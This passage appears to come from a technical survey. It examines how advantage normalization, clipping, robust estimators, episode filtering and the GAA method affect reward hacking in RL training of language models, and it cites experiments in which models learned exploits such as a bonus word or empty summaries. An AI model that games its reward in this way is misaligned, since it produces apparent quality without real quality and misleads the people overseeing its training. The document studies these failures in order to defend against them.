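The cause is a cancellation in groups where every attempt fails. The task reward is then 0 for all of them, and only the prediction reward $\lambda s_i$ differs, where $\lambda$ is its coefficient. Leaving aside a small penalty for invalid actions, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda \bar{s}}{\lambda \sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}.$$

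Normalization cancels the coefficient, so cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01 left the largest advantages in these groups at about 7, and training still collapsed. Advantages could get this large because the software pooled every step of a group's four attempts, up to 200 values, which raised the limit to about 14. With only one value per attempt, an advantage of 7 would be impossible.

Removing only the division by the standard deviation prevented the collapse. The 4-billion-parameter model then succeeded on 51.6% of tasks, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO without the prediction reward. Switching off the division after a collapse did not help. Wang also tried a reward that had the same variance but was random, so the model could not influence it. Success fell to 23.4% but never to zero, so amplified noise accounts for part of the damage and exploitation for the rest. Most of these comparisons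 used one run each, although the collapse occurred at all three model sizes.

Fu and colleagues credited GRPO's normalization with preventing reward hacking in their experiment. Wang's result suggests that this protection depends on the size of the exploit. When most attempts at the task fail, normalization can turn a negligible flaw into the main thing the policy learns.

### Leaving out the standard deviation

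*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* introduces Dr. GRPO, a variant that only subtracts the group mean, so it no longer protects against large exploits when rewards are unbounded. In the running example, the exploit again gets its full advantage of 15, while the best honest response stays at 0.

Leaving each response out of its own baseline does not solve this either. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the leave-one-out advantage is Dr. GRPO's advantage multiplied by $G/(G-1)$. The exploit would get an advantage of 17.1, and the best honest response would still get 0.

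With a pass-or-fail verifier, no advantage can exceed 1 even without the division, so the main effect is on how much weight each prompt gets. A lone success in a group of eight has an advantage of 0.88 under Dr. GRPO, 2.3 times that of each accepted response in a group with five. Under GRPO, the ratio is 3.4. For very large groups, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the exact objectives. Dr. GRPO maximizes the acceptance rate $p$, while GRPO maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, so GRPO gives an improvement on a prompt the weight

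$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

This weight is 2 at an acceptance rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%. If the policy passes a prompt only by using an exploit, and does so 1% of the time, GRPO gives that prompt about five times the weight of one with a 50% acceptance rate. Dr. GRPO removes this extra weight, which slows the early spread of the exploit but slows the spread of a rare correct solution just as much.

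The difference is smaller in practice because groups are small. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) notes that with binary rewards and at most 16 responses, the standard deviation of a group containing both rewards is at least 0.24. It is also at most 0.5, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of two prompts by at most a factor of about two. In five training runs with groups of eight, *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that the division gave prompts labeled unlearnable only 17% more weight than easy ones, on the steps where they contributed.

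Dr. GRPO also drops a division by response length. In the original GRPO, this division gives a long wrong answer a smaller penalty per token than a short one, which encourages the policy to make its wrong answers longer. Removing it takes away one incentive for padding, whatever reward function is used.

Dividing by the standard deviation sometimes helps. *GDPO* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for the output format. GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time. Without the division, it did so 0% of the time, averaged over five runs, although accuracy was nearly the same. As a compromise, *TRiMS* subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This keeps the overall scale steady without enlarging the differences in groups whose rewards are nearly equal. But an exploit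 with a very large reward would shrink the learning signal on every prompt in the batch instead of only its own.

### Clipping the advantage

A designer can also clip advantages, replacing any above a limit $c$ with $c$ and any below $-c$ with $-c$. In the running example, clipping at a limit of 1 after group normalization reduces the exploit's advantage from 2.59 to 1 and leaves the other seven responses' advantages unchanged, since none exceeds 0.69 in magnitude.

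Clipping advantages after normalization cannot undo the effect of normalization itself, however. The best honest response still has an advantage of 0, whereas capping rewards at 6 before normalization raises it to 1.12. The clipped advantages also sum to −1.59 rather than zero, so the update on balance makes the sampled responses less likely. In a language model, some of that probability goes to responses outside the batch, whose quality no one has checked.

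*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) uses "advantage clipping" for a different rule, which keeps advantages positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones so that a length penalty cannot reverse the sign. If a flawed verifier decides which answers are correct, every exploit that passes it gets a positive advantage.

### Clipping the probability ratio

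PPO's own clipping acts on the probability ratio rather than the advantage. As *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) explains, this clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio further past the boundary in the direction the advantage favors. Whether a response still contributes to the update therefore depends on both the ratio and the sign of the advantage.

| Advantage | Ratio below $1-\epsilon$ | Ratio between the limits | Ratio above $1+\epsilon$ |
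|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Contributes | Contributes | No gradient |
| Negative | No gradient | Contributes | Contributes |

The sign of an action's advantage determines whether the update makes that action more or less likely. Clipping never changes the sign, so an exploit with a positive advantage can keep becoming more likely from batch to batch.

Clipping limits even the size of a policy update only loosely. As *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) points out, training that takes only one gradient step per batch never clips, so the clipped objective reduces to the plain policy gradient. The 20% limit on growth also assumes small steps. In the first section's example, a single step raised the exploit's probability from 12.5% to 44%, a ratio of 3.5. Clipping would not have prevented that step, and afterwards the exploit's own term in the objective would have had no gradient to lower its probability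 again.

The ratios can also drift. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), a survey of GRPO for image and video generation, describes a method called GRPO-Guard. Its developers found that the average ratio fell persistently below 1 during training. If the average is 0.9, a response's ratio can rise a third above it before reaching the upper limit of 1.2. GRPO-Guard divides each ratio by the average to center the limits again.

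Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, list reward hacking among the problems of ratio clipping and replace the clip with a smooth quadratic penalty on large changes in probability. They report less exploitation of verbosity and competitive instruction-following performance. The penalty doesn't depend on whether a response is honest, so the gain probably comes from steadier control of update size rather than from recognizing exploits.

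### Ratio clipping with random rewards

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can learn anything from ratio clipping alone. Earlier researchers had found that some Qwen models got better at mathematics when a coin flip decided the reward, and had suggested clipping as the cause. With a 20% clipping limit, a token's probability can rise from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. Clipping might therefore favor outputs the model already gives a high probability, which could help if those outputs are mostly right.

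Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on coin-flip rewards with and without clipping. Validation accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in these runs, and Chen and colleagues report that it usually affects under 1% of tokens in GRPO training. They calculated that, for their settings, the unclipped part of the objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

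Clipping steadily concentrated the policy's probability on a few responses, whereas the policy became more varied without it. Clipping also prevented instability. Without it, a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved from 65.6% to 76.6% accuracy in 100 steps, but its gradients exploded around step 150 and its accuracy dropped sharply.

These experiments suggest that ratio clipping is unlikely to suppress exploits selectively, because it affects less than 1% of tokens and carries no useful information about which responses are good. They do not measure reward hacking, since a coin-flip reward cannot be exploited.

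### Which ablations measured exploitation

Most experiments that switch advantage normalization on and off measure only performance. The largest, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020), trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots while varying over 50 design choices. Normalizing advantages within each minibatch made little difference to performance. The study scored agents by the same reward they trained on, so an exploit would have counted as success.

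Newer results on verifiable tasks are similar. *Magistral* (2025) compared normalizing over minibatches, normalizing over groups, and not normalizing, and found no significant difference in evaluation scores or response length. In the control tasks of *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, GRPO with and without the division scored within 0.003 of each other in nearly every setting.

The division matters more with graded or noisy rewards. In the ablation in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications*, training improved faster and reached a higher peak reward without the division, but a higher training reward could also be a sign of exploitation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) gives better evidence because it used outside benchmarks. With a learned reward model, removing the division improved both win rates and answer diversity. This is because when responses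 are about equally good, most of the difference in their scores is noise, and dividing by a small standard deviation turns that noise into large advantages. The division would amplify a reward model's systematic errors in the same way.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) comes closest to testing advantage clipping against reward hacking. With plain PPO, a 7-billion-parameter chat model learned fixed patterns that the reward model scored highly, and its rewards developed a long tail. The training loss looked normal, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the answers to be better. The hacked model wrote longer responses, had a larger KL divergence from its starting point, and had a lower perplexity, meaning that it gave higher probability to the words it wrote.

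The researchers then tracked these warning signs while normalizing and clipping rewards and advantages. Limiting either made training more stable than plain PPO, and a strict limit on advantages worked much like clipping the rewards. But in some settings that looked stable at first, such as normalized rewards clipped at 0.3, the warning signs kept rising slowly. The researchers concluded that the model would still collapse into fixed patterns if training continued. In those settings, the limits delayed the exploit but did not remove the incentive for it.

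### A limit on each update does not limit the total

Such a limit can often achieve only a delay, and a small example shows why. A model completes the phrase "We had a" with either "wedding", which gets a reward of 1, or "party", which gets 0.5. Each word starts with a probability of 50%. The baseline is a value estimate that starts at 0. It always moves all the way to the latest reward, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Each update adds the advantage to the logit of the chosen word.

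| Episode | Word | Advantage | Probability of "wedding" afterwards | New value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wedding | +1 | 73% | 1 |
| 2 | party | −0.5 | 82% | 0.5 |
| 3 | party | 0 | 82% | 0.5 |
| 4 | wedding | +0.5 | 88% | 1 |

After the first episode, no advantage exceeds 0.5 in magnitude. Yet each time the model switches to "party" and back, the gap between the two logits grows by 1. After ten cycles, the odds in favor of "wedding" are about 60,000 to 1. Clipping every advantage at 0.1 would reduce the growth to 0.2 per cycle, but the gap would still grow without limit.

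The jumpy value estimate exaggerates the problem without being its only cause. Suppose the baseline is always the exact expected reward. If $p$ is the probability of "wedding", its advantage is $0.5(1-p)$ and that of "party" is $-0.5p$. The expected growth of the gap per update is then

$$p \cdot 0.5(1-p) + (1-p) \cdot 0.5p = p(1-p),$$

which is always positive. The growth slows down as "wedding" takes over, but the policy still approaches certainty. Group normalization makes even the size of the reward difference irrelevant. In any group that contains both words, the advantages would be the same if "party" earned 0.999.

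One proposed remedy changes the baseline so that the total reinforcement is finite. The action-conditioned TD error subtracts the estimated value of the chosen action instead of the average value of the situation:

$$A^*(s, a) = r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s, a).$$

In the example, the first "wedding" still gets an advantage of 1, and the first "party" gets 0.5. After that, the model correctly predicts each word's reward, so both advantages are 0. The logits stay at 1 and 0.5, and "wedding" ends with a probability of 62%. An exploit would likewise stop being reinforced once the model could predict its reward.

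This limits the total without distinguishing exploits from honest responses. If each update adds $\eta$ times the advantage to a logit, each response in the running example gains $\eta$ times its reward in total. The final policy is therefore proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{\eta r}$, which is also the best policy under a KL penalty with $\beta = 1/\eta$. An $\eta$ small enough to suppress the exploit would also prevent nearly all useful learning, as the KL penalty did.

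It is also unclear whether the method works outside such simple cases. In one experiment, a small transformer played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against its own previous move. Trained with PPO, it quickly settled on alternating between cooperation and defection, the strategy with the highest return. With the action-conditioned error, it kept a mixture of strategies, but the mixture varied between runs and seemed to drift slowly toward choosing at random. If the drift is real, the method would erase useful learning along with any exploit. The game had no flawed reward, so the experiment could not test for exploitation directly.

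## Medians, trimmed means and other robust estimators

Each response's advantage depends on the mean and standard deviation of its group's scores, and one extreme score moves both. Robust estimators are statistics that a few extreme values cannot move far. Replacing the mean with a robust estimator protects honest responses from an exploit's effect on the baseline, but it does not limit how strongly the update reinforces the exploit itself. Replacing the standard deviation with its usual robust counterpart makes that reinforcement much stronger.

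### Estimating the middle of a group

The table shows the mean and five robust estimators for the eight scores of the running example. The last column gives the number of bad scores, however extreme, that each estimator tolerates in a group of eight.

| Estimator | Rule | Value | Bad scores tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average all scores | 5 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and lowest score and average the rest | 3.17 | 1 |
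| Winsorized mean | Replace the highest and lowest score with their nearest neighbors, then average | 3.25 | 1 |
| Median-of-means | Average the scores in four pairs and take the median of the averages | 3 | 1 |
| Median | Take the middle of the sorted scores | 3 | 3 |
| Huber estimator, limit 1 | Limit how hard each score can pull on the estimate | 3 | 3 |

The Huber estimator is the standard example of a bounded-influence estimator. It is the value $m$ that solves

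$$\sum_{j} \mathrm{clip}(r_j - m,\, -k,\, k) = 0.$$

The exploit can add at most $k$ to this sum, whether it scores 20 or 20,000. With a very large $k$ the solution is the mean, and as $k$ shrinks it approaches the median.

The general measure of an estimator's tolerance to corrupted data is its breakdown point, which *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) defines as the smallest share of corrupted data that can push the estimate to infinity. The median has a breakdown point of one half, the highest possible for an estimator that shifts and scales with the data. Trimmed means have breakdown points between zero and one half, depending on how much they trim, according to *On a Fast, Robust Estimator of the Mode*.

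The error of median-of-means also depends on how the bad scores are spread across blocks. Li and colleagues simulated 128 observations in eight blocks of 16 and shifted 16 of them by 8 units. When all the shifted observations were in one block, the typical error of median-of-means was 0.12. With two in every block, each block's average moved by one unit and the error was 1.01, no better than the ordinary mean's. A policy can produce exploits in any block, so they are more likely to be spread out than confined to one.

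### A robust baseline leaves the exploit's lead intact

With the median of 3 as the baseline, the response scoring 5 has an advantage of +2 and the one scoring 4 has +1, compared with 0 and −1 under the mean. The median therefore undoes the harm the exploit did to the honest responses, but it also raises the exploit's own advantage from 15 to 17.

This change of baseline has no effect in the eight-response policy, where only differences between advantages matter, so one update still brings the exploit's probability to 44%. For sampled groups, Li and colleagues prove that if each response's baseline is computed only from the other responses, the expected update for a prompt points in the direction that raises expected proxy reward, whichever estimator is used. A better baseline makes the update less noisy, but the update still favors the exploit if the exploit earns the most proxy reward.

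The choice of scale matters more. The usual robust alternative to the standard deviation is the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the scores from their own median. In the example, the MAD is 1 and the standard deviation is 5.8. Dividing by the MAD gives the exploit an advantage of 17, compared with 2.59 under GRPO. The advantage is smaller under GRPO only because the exploit's score inflates the standard deviation but not the MAD.

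Li and colleagues show in their Proposition 2.2 that no choice of a shared scale avoids this problem. Suppose one reward grows by $\Delta$ while the baseline $m_\Delta$ stays bounded, as a robust baseline does. Each response's advantage is

$$C_i = \frac{r_i - m_\Delta}{d_\Delta},$$

where $d_\Delta$ is the scale for the whole group. If $d_\Delta$ stays bounded, the outlier's advantage grows without limit. If the outlier's advantage stays bounded, $d_\Delta$ must grow at least in proportion to $\Delta$, and every other response's advantage shrinks to 0. The proof only compares numerators. The outlier's is about $\Delta$, the others' are bounded, and all of them have the same denominator.

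Escaping this choice takes a step that treats large distances differently from small ones. Li and colleagues pass each distance $u$ from the baseline through

$$\chi_\kappa(u) = \frac{u}{\sqrt{1 + (u/\kappa)^2}},$$

which is close to $u$ for small distances and never exceeds the limit $\kappa$. With a limit of 5, the exploit's distance of 17 becomes 4.80 and the best honest response's distance of 2 becomes 1.86. The table compares these treatments after one update with a step size of 0.1, starting from a true quality of 2.5.

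| Treatment | Exploit's advantage | Best honest response's advantage | Exploit's new probability | New expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation (GRPO) | 2.59 | 0 | 16.1% | 2.42 |
| Median and root-mean-square distance from it | 2.78 | +0.33 | 15.9% | 2.42 |
| Median and MAD | 17 | +2 | 44.0% | 1.69 |
| Median and bounded map, limit 5 | 4.80 | +1.86 | 18.9% | 2.44 |
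| Median and bounded map, limit 1 | 1.00 | +0.89 | 13.7% | 2.53 |
| Exploit dropped, mean of the other seven | none | +2.14 | 12.4% | 2.64 |

The top three treatments differ only in how far the policy moves. Subtracting one number and dividing by another leaves the exploit's lead over the best honest response at 3.75 times the gap between the best and worst honest responses. The bounded map reduces this ratio to 0.79 with a limit of 5 and to 0.06 with a limit of 1. Only the tighter limit raises true quality, but the exploit still has the highest advantage and becomes slightly more common.

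Dropping the exploit works best here, but it requires a rule for what to drop. A rule that rejects scores more than three MADs above the median would drop everything above 6. An exploit scoring 6 would be kept and have the highest advantage in the group, while a real breakthrough scoring 20 would get no reinforcement.

An exploit may also have an ordinary score. In *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks*, Byun and Perrault (2024) report that a reward model for summaries gave one empty summary a score of 6.66, while the policy they trained against it averaged 6.13. An outlier rule would not reject a score so close to the average.

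### MC-GRPO

The best-documented benefit of a median baseline is in small groups. Kim (2026) observes in *MC-GRPO* that GRPO loses accuracy when it samples only a few responses per prompt, and attributes part of the loss to sign flips in the advantages. In a small group, one high score can raise the mean above the scores of responses that are better than the policy's average, and the update then pushes down responses it should have reinforced. The exploit in the running example does this to the responses scoring 3 and 4.

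To measure how often small samples give an advantage the wrong sign, Kim sampled 128 responses to each of 250 prompts and used all 128 to determine the correct sign of each response's advantage. Kim then recomputed the baseline from random subsets of two, four or eight responses. Signs flipped most often in the smallest subsets, and less often with a median baseline than with a mean. In a separate experiment, deliberately flipping 5% of the signs during training lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

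Sign errors also occur in PPO. Byun and Perrault found that normalizing advantages over a minibatch often changed the advantage's sign for more than 5% of samples in Atari games, and usually for more than 10% in simulated robotics tasks. Whether a sample's sign flips depends on the other samples in the minibatch.

MC-GRPO centers the rewards on the median and divides by the MAD. The median of two scores equals their mean, so the method samples one extra response to make the group size odd. It then leaves out the median response, whose advantage is 0, so the number of responses in the update stays the same. Kim trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. With two responses per update, accuracy rose from 78.90% to 83.54%.

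| Responses per update | GRPO | GRPO with one extra sample | MC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.9% | 79.7% | 83.5% |
| 4 | 81.3% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| 8 | 84.5% | 83.3% | 84.6% |

The middle column shows a control for the extra sampling, which computes ordinary advantages from the larger group and drops the response whose advantage is closest to 0. The control gained little or nothing, so the extra response alone does not explain the improvement. However, the paper's tables are inconsistent about whether the two-response run sampled three or four responses, so the control may not match that run exactly. With eight responses per update, the benefit nearly disappeared on GSM8K, though two of the three models trained on harder math problems still gained more than a point.

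The high outliers in this experiment were presumably correct answers, because the rewards came from checking the final answer. MC-GRPO strongly reinforces such an answer while protecting the other responses from its effect on the baseline, and it would do the same for an exploit. Kim did not measure reward hacking and cautions that the results may not carry over to learned reward models.

The method has a further problem with binary rewards. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) points out that the median of zeros and ones is itself 0 or 1. When at most half of the responses pass, each success has an advantage of 1 before scaling and each failure has 0, so only successes contribute to the update. When more than half pass, only failures contribute. In the earlier group of seven exploits and one rejected response, the exploits have an advantage of 0 and the rejected response, which may be an honest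 attempt, has −1.

The MAD does even worse with binary rewards. In a group with an odd number of scores, more than half equal the median, so the median distance from it is always 0. The denominator is then only the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, so any nonzero advantage becomes enormous. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) counts both inflation and deflation as failures of scale estimates. AdamW, the optimizer Kim used, largely cancels a scale common to all prompts, but prompts with a MAD of 0 would still far outweigh the others.

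### RoVR-GSPO

Li and colleagues' RoVR-GSPO combines a robust baseline with the bounded map. It modifies group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a variant of GRPO that uses one probability ratio per response instead of one per token. RoVR-GSPO calculates advantages in three steps.

1. Split the group into blocks, compute a smooth version of the Huber estimator in each, and combine the results. The combination starts from their median and adds a correction that makes it less noisy.
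2. Subtract this baseline from every reward and pass the difference through the bounded map.
3. Divide by the root mean square of the mapped values.

A separate part of the method applies similar estimators to token probabilities, so that a few unusual tokens cannot determine a response's probability ratio.

Blocks give limited protection in small groups. Tolerating one entirely bad block requires at least three blocks, and tolerating one bad score in each of the others requires at least three scores per block. A group therefore needs at least nine responses for both protections, and the running example has eight.

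Li and colleagues also ran the previous section's test on saved reward-model scores with their method. Shifting a score by 16 standard deviations, the largest shift tested, moved the group's mean by one standard deviation but the robust baseline by only 0.06. With the robust baseline alone, the other responses' advantages kept 3.5% of their original contrast, about the same as with ordinary normalization. Adding the bounded map raised this to 52.0%. This matches Proposition 2.2, because the shifted score inflated the common scale 28-fold without the map and less than twofold with it.

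The limit in this test was about six times the typical spread of scores within a group. An equivalent limit in the running example would be about 7.5. It would preserve the differences between honest responses well, but the exploit's lead would still be 1.3 times the gap between the best and worst honest responses.

In training, RoVR-GSPO had a higher average accuracy than GSPO in all 20 combinations of model, reward and math benchmark. Its average gains across five benchmarks were larger with a learned reward model than with an answer checker.

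| Model | Gain with answer checker | Gain with reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 2.08 points | 3.97 points |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.27 points | 1.96 points |

Only a small part of these gains seems to come from handling unusual rewards. For the Qwen model with the learned reward, robust advantages alone added 1.00 point, the robust token calculation alone added 2.20, and both together added 3.97. About two thirds of the 1.00 point came from AIME 2025, a 30-problem contest where the model solved on average one more problem per run.

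In a summarization experiment, Li and colleagues trained two models with an automatic score of factual consistency as the reward, but evaluated them with ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary. RoVR-GSPO improved ROUGE slightly for both models, in a single run each. They did not test whether either method led to reward hacking, so the gains could come entirely from less noisy training.

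### Guarantees for rewards with heavy tails

Some robust methods come with proofs, but the proofs rely on assumptions that an exploit violates. The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of actions, each with its own unknown reward distribution. Regret is the expected reward the agent loses by not always choosing the action with the highest mean reward.

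Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, studied rewards whose extreme values are too common for the usual analysis. Their agent estimates each action's mean with a robust estimator, adds a margin for uncertainty, and picks the action with the highest total. One version uses a truncated mean, which counts any reward beyond a limit as 0 and raises the limit as observations accumulate. Suppose the average of $|X|^{1+\varepsilon}$ is at most 1 for every action's reward $X$, with $0 < \varepsilon \le 1$. Over $n$ choices, an action whose mean falls short of the best one by a gap $\Delta$ then adds at most

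$$8\,(4/\Delta)^{1/\varepsilon} \log n + 5\Delta$$

to the regret. With $\varepsilon = 1$, which corresponds to finite variance, regret grows no faster than the usual rate for bounded rewards.

*Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (2021) notes that truncated means and median-of-means lose their guarantees when the mean does not exist. The truncated mean also suits reward models poorly because its cutoff is centered on 0, and reward-model scores have no natural zero. Bubeck and colleagues offer median-of-means as an alternative that does not depend on where zero is.

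The theorem assumes that each action's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that the agent's goal is to find the action with the highest mean observed reward. Robust estimation protects the agent from mistaking a lucky draw for a good action. An exploit that yields a reward of 20 every time has a mean of 20, so the agent will find it, and the guarantee limits how often the agent chooses anything else. The same holds for an exploit that yields 20,000 one time in a thousand and zero otherwise, though the agent needs many more tries to recognize its value.

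### Filtering corrupted episodes

A second kind of guarantee is closer to the problem of reward exploitation because it allows some rewards to be wrong. In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) assume an adversary who knows the algorithm, watches the training, and can replace the rewards and outcomes in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of episodes (complete attempts at the task). They prove three results, stated here without constants or logarithmic factors.

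| Setting | Loss compared with the best policy | With 1% of episodes corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Any algorithm, in the worst case | At least of order $\varepsilon$ | 0.01 |
| Natural policy gradient, corrupted rewards between 0 and 1 | At most of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | 0.1 |
| Filtered policy gradient, unlimited corrupted rewards | At most of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.32 |

In this setting, natural policy gradient fits a linear regression to the rewards at each update. It needs no special defense when the corrupted rewards are bounded, which is another argument for capping rewards. The lower limit in the table arises because the adversary can make two different tasks look alike. Moya and colleagues' proofs about verifiers use the same idea.

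The filtered version replaces the ordinary regression with one that removes suspicious episodes. It fits the regression, finds the direction in which the episodes' gradients vary most, and scores each episode by how far its gradient is from the average in that direction. If the average score is too high, it drops the episodes whose scores are above a random threshold and fits the regression again.

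Zhang and colleagues tested a neural-network version on six simulated robotics tasks. They corrupted 1% of episodes by reversing the sign of the rewards and multiplying them by up to 64. Under the strongest attack, ordinary training failed completely, while the filtered version performed as well as training on clean data. With a factor of 100, the filtered version still taught a simulated cheetah to run forward, while ordinary training taught it to run backward. The filter caught more of the corrupted episodes as the attack grew stronger, so it would probably miss many small exploits.

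The proof makes strong assumptions about the task. Action values must be a linear function of known features, clean rewards must have bounded variance, and training must start from situations that cover those a good policy would visit. The experiments suggest that the method can work without the linear assumption, but the limit on the share of corrupted episodes is harder to drop.

### When exploits become the majority

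An adversary with a 1% budget corrupts 1% of episodes however the policy behaves, but an exploit has no fixed budget. Its frequency depends on the policy, so each update that reinforces it raises its share of the next batch. At the 20% growth per batch from the first section, the exploit in the running example makes up more than half of the batch after eight batches. The filter's guarantee fails even earlier if the exploit's share of any single update exceeds a certain constant.

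Small groups reach the breaking point at a lower overall exploit rate, because the exploit's share varies from group to group. When exploits make up 20% of all responses, about 6% of groups of eight contain at least four, enough to move the median. This figure probably varies by prompt, because an exploit may work much better on some prompts than on others.

Suppose a group contains five exploits scoring 20 and three honest responses scoring 1, 3 and 5. The median is now 20, so the exploits have an advantage of 0 and the best honest response has −15 before scaling. The MAD is 0, and dividing by it would make the penalties on honest responses enormous. The bounded map with a limit of 5 gives the best honest response −4.74 and the worst −4.84, which removes almost all of the difference between them. A filter that removes the minority would discard all three honest responses and leave only exploits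 with an advantage of 0, which provide no training signal.

When an exploit becomes common, its advantage also shrinks under ordinary normalization, but a robust estimator then treats the honest responses as outliers. A designer could prevent this by computing the median and spread from the original model's responses, much as PAR compares each response with fixed references. The exploit would then remain an outlier however common it became, but so would any honest response much better than the original model could produce.

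## Penalizing tokens that are far better than average

A robust estimator or filter can at best stop an update from reinforcing an exploit. *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a method (GAA) that goes further by making an action less likely when it is much better than the alternatives. GAA works on single tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model generates one at a time.

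GAA assumes that an exploit is a sharp peak in reward, where a policy earns far more than almost identical policies. Good writing depends on many word choices together, so using a few tokens slightly more often should change its quality only slightly. If such a small change raises the reward a lot, the reward is probably flawed. In the running example, moving ten percentage points of probability from an average honest response to the best honest one raises the expected reward by 0.2, while moving them to the exploit raises it by 1.7.

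### The algorithm

GAA adds a second term to the PPO update.

1. At each position in a response, the algorithm notes the most probable next token $x^\star$, without adding it to the response.
2. It estimates that token's advantage as $A(x^\star) = V(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, x^\star) - V(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, where $V$ is the value function.
3. It subtracts the advantage of the token that the policy actually sampled and expresses the difference in standard deviations of the sampled advantages. Call this excess $z$.
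4. It changes the parameters by $a \nabla J_x + b \nabla J_{x^\star}$, where $J_x$ is the usual objective for the sampled token and $J_{x^\star}$ is the same objective for the most probable token.

If $p$ is the probability of $x^\star$, the coefficients are

$$a = (1-p)(1+z) + p(1-z)^{10}, \qquad b = -(1-p)z - p\left[1 - (1-z)^{10}\right].$$

Since $b$ is never positive, the second term is a descent step that makes a suspiciously good token less likely. The post gives a range of 0 to 2 for $a$, which is correct only if $z$ stays between 0 and 1, so the code presumably limits $z$. Without a limit, a token with $p = 0.5$ and an excess of 3 would have a $b$ of about +510, which would turn the penalty into a huge reward.

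| Probability of the top token | Excess $z$ | Weight $a$ on the usual update | Weight $b$ on the top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.09 | −0.27 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.80 | −1 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.22 | −0.82 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.20 | −1 |

A small excess brings a penalty three times as strong at a probability of 90% as at 10%. The reason is that the top token's expected lead over a random sample is

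$$\sum_{x \ne x^\star} \pi(x)\,\big(V(x^\star) - V(x)\big),$$

which shrinks toward 0 as the policy concentrates on $x^\star$. The same lead is therefore more surprising when the token is already very likely.

Ideally, the algorithm would check the token with the highest value instead of the most probable one, but finding that token would require running the value function separately for every token in the vocabulary. The post argues that training eventually makes the highest-value token the most probable one.

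### GAA on the eight responses

This shortcut makes GAA act late. If each of the eight responses is a single token and the one scoring 5 is very slightly more probable than the rest, its advantage is 0, the same as the average. With one $z$ for the whole batch, it has no excess and receives no penalty. The exploit gets its full reinforcement and rises to 44%, as in ordinary training.

Now the exploit is the most probable response, with an advantage 1.1 standard deviations above the average. With eight new samples, the expected ordinary update would raise the exploit's share to 97%. GAA lowers it to 30% instead, and expected true quality recovers from 1.7 to 2.2. If the code computes $z$ separately for each sampled token, the excess is 0 whenever the policy samples the exploit, so the exploit gets its full reinforcement and its share still rises to 74%.

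Even with one $z$ per batch, the penalty disappears once another response becomes more probable than the exploit. The exploit's share would therefore tend to stay near that point instead of falling to zero. The two terms of the update also cancel when the exploit's share is about 50%. Above that share, GAA with these coefficients slows the exploit's growth but doesn't reverse it. Extra multipliers on $p$ and $z$, which the post allows, would move this threshold.

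### A test with one bonus word

In a test on GPT-2 small, 50 agents were trained with GAA and 50 with ordinary RLHF to continue the phrase "Of the existential philosophers,". A sentiment classifier supplied the reward, which typically ranged from −0.5 for very negative text to 0.5 for very positive text. Any output containing the word "Nietzsche" earned 1.0 instead, so an average reward well above 0.5 was a sign of exploitation.

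The word appeared in 85% of the ordinary agents' outputs and 26% of the GAA agents' outputs. The GAA agents' average reward stayed below 0.5 for most of training but rose above it near the end. GAA at least delayed the exploit, but longer training might have narrowed the gap.

The two groups did not differ significantly on the sentiment reward without the bonus (−0.002 ± 0.025). The author concludes that GAA reduced exploitation without lowering performance. But this evaluation did not penalize the bonus word, so it could not show that GAA improved true quality. The author thought of adding a penalty for redundancy only after seeing the results, and decided that rerunning the experiment with one would compromise its integrity.

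GAA's outputs also had a much lower KL divergence from the original model. Selective suppression would produce equal sentiment at a lower divergence, but the equal scores are little evidence of this if neither group's sentiment improved much during training. The experiment also didn't compare GAA with a smaller step size or a stronger KL penalty, either of which might have delayed the exploit too.

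GAA needs an extra pass through the model and an extra gradient calculation. Training took 1.5 to 2.4 times as long as ordinary RLHF in tests with outputs of 4 to 32 tokens.

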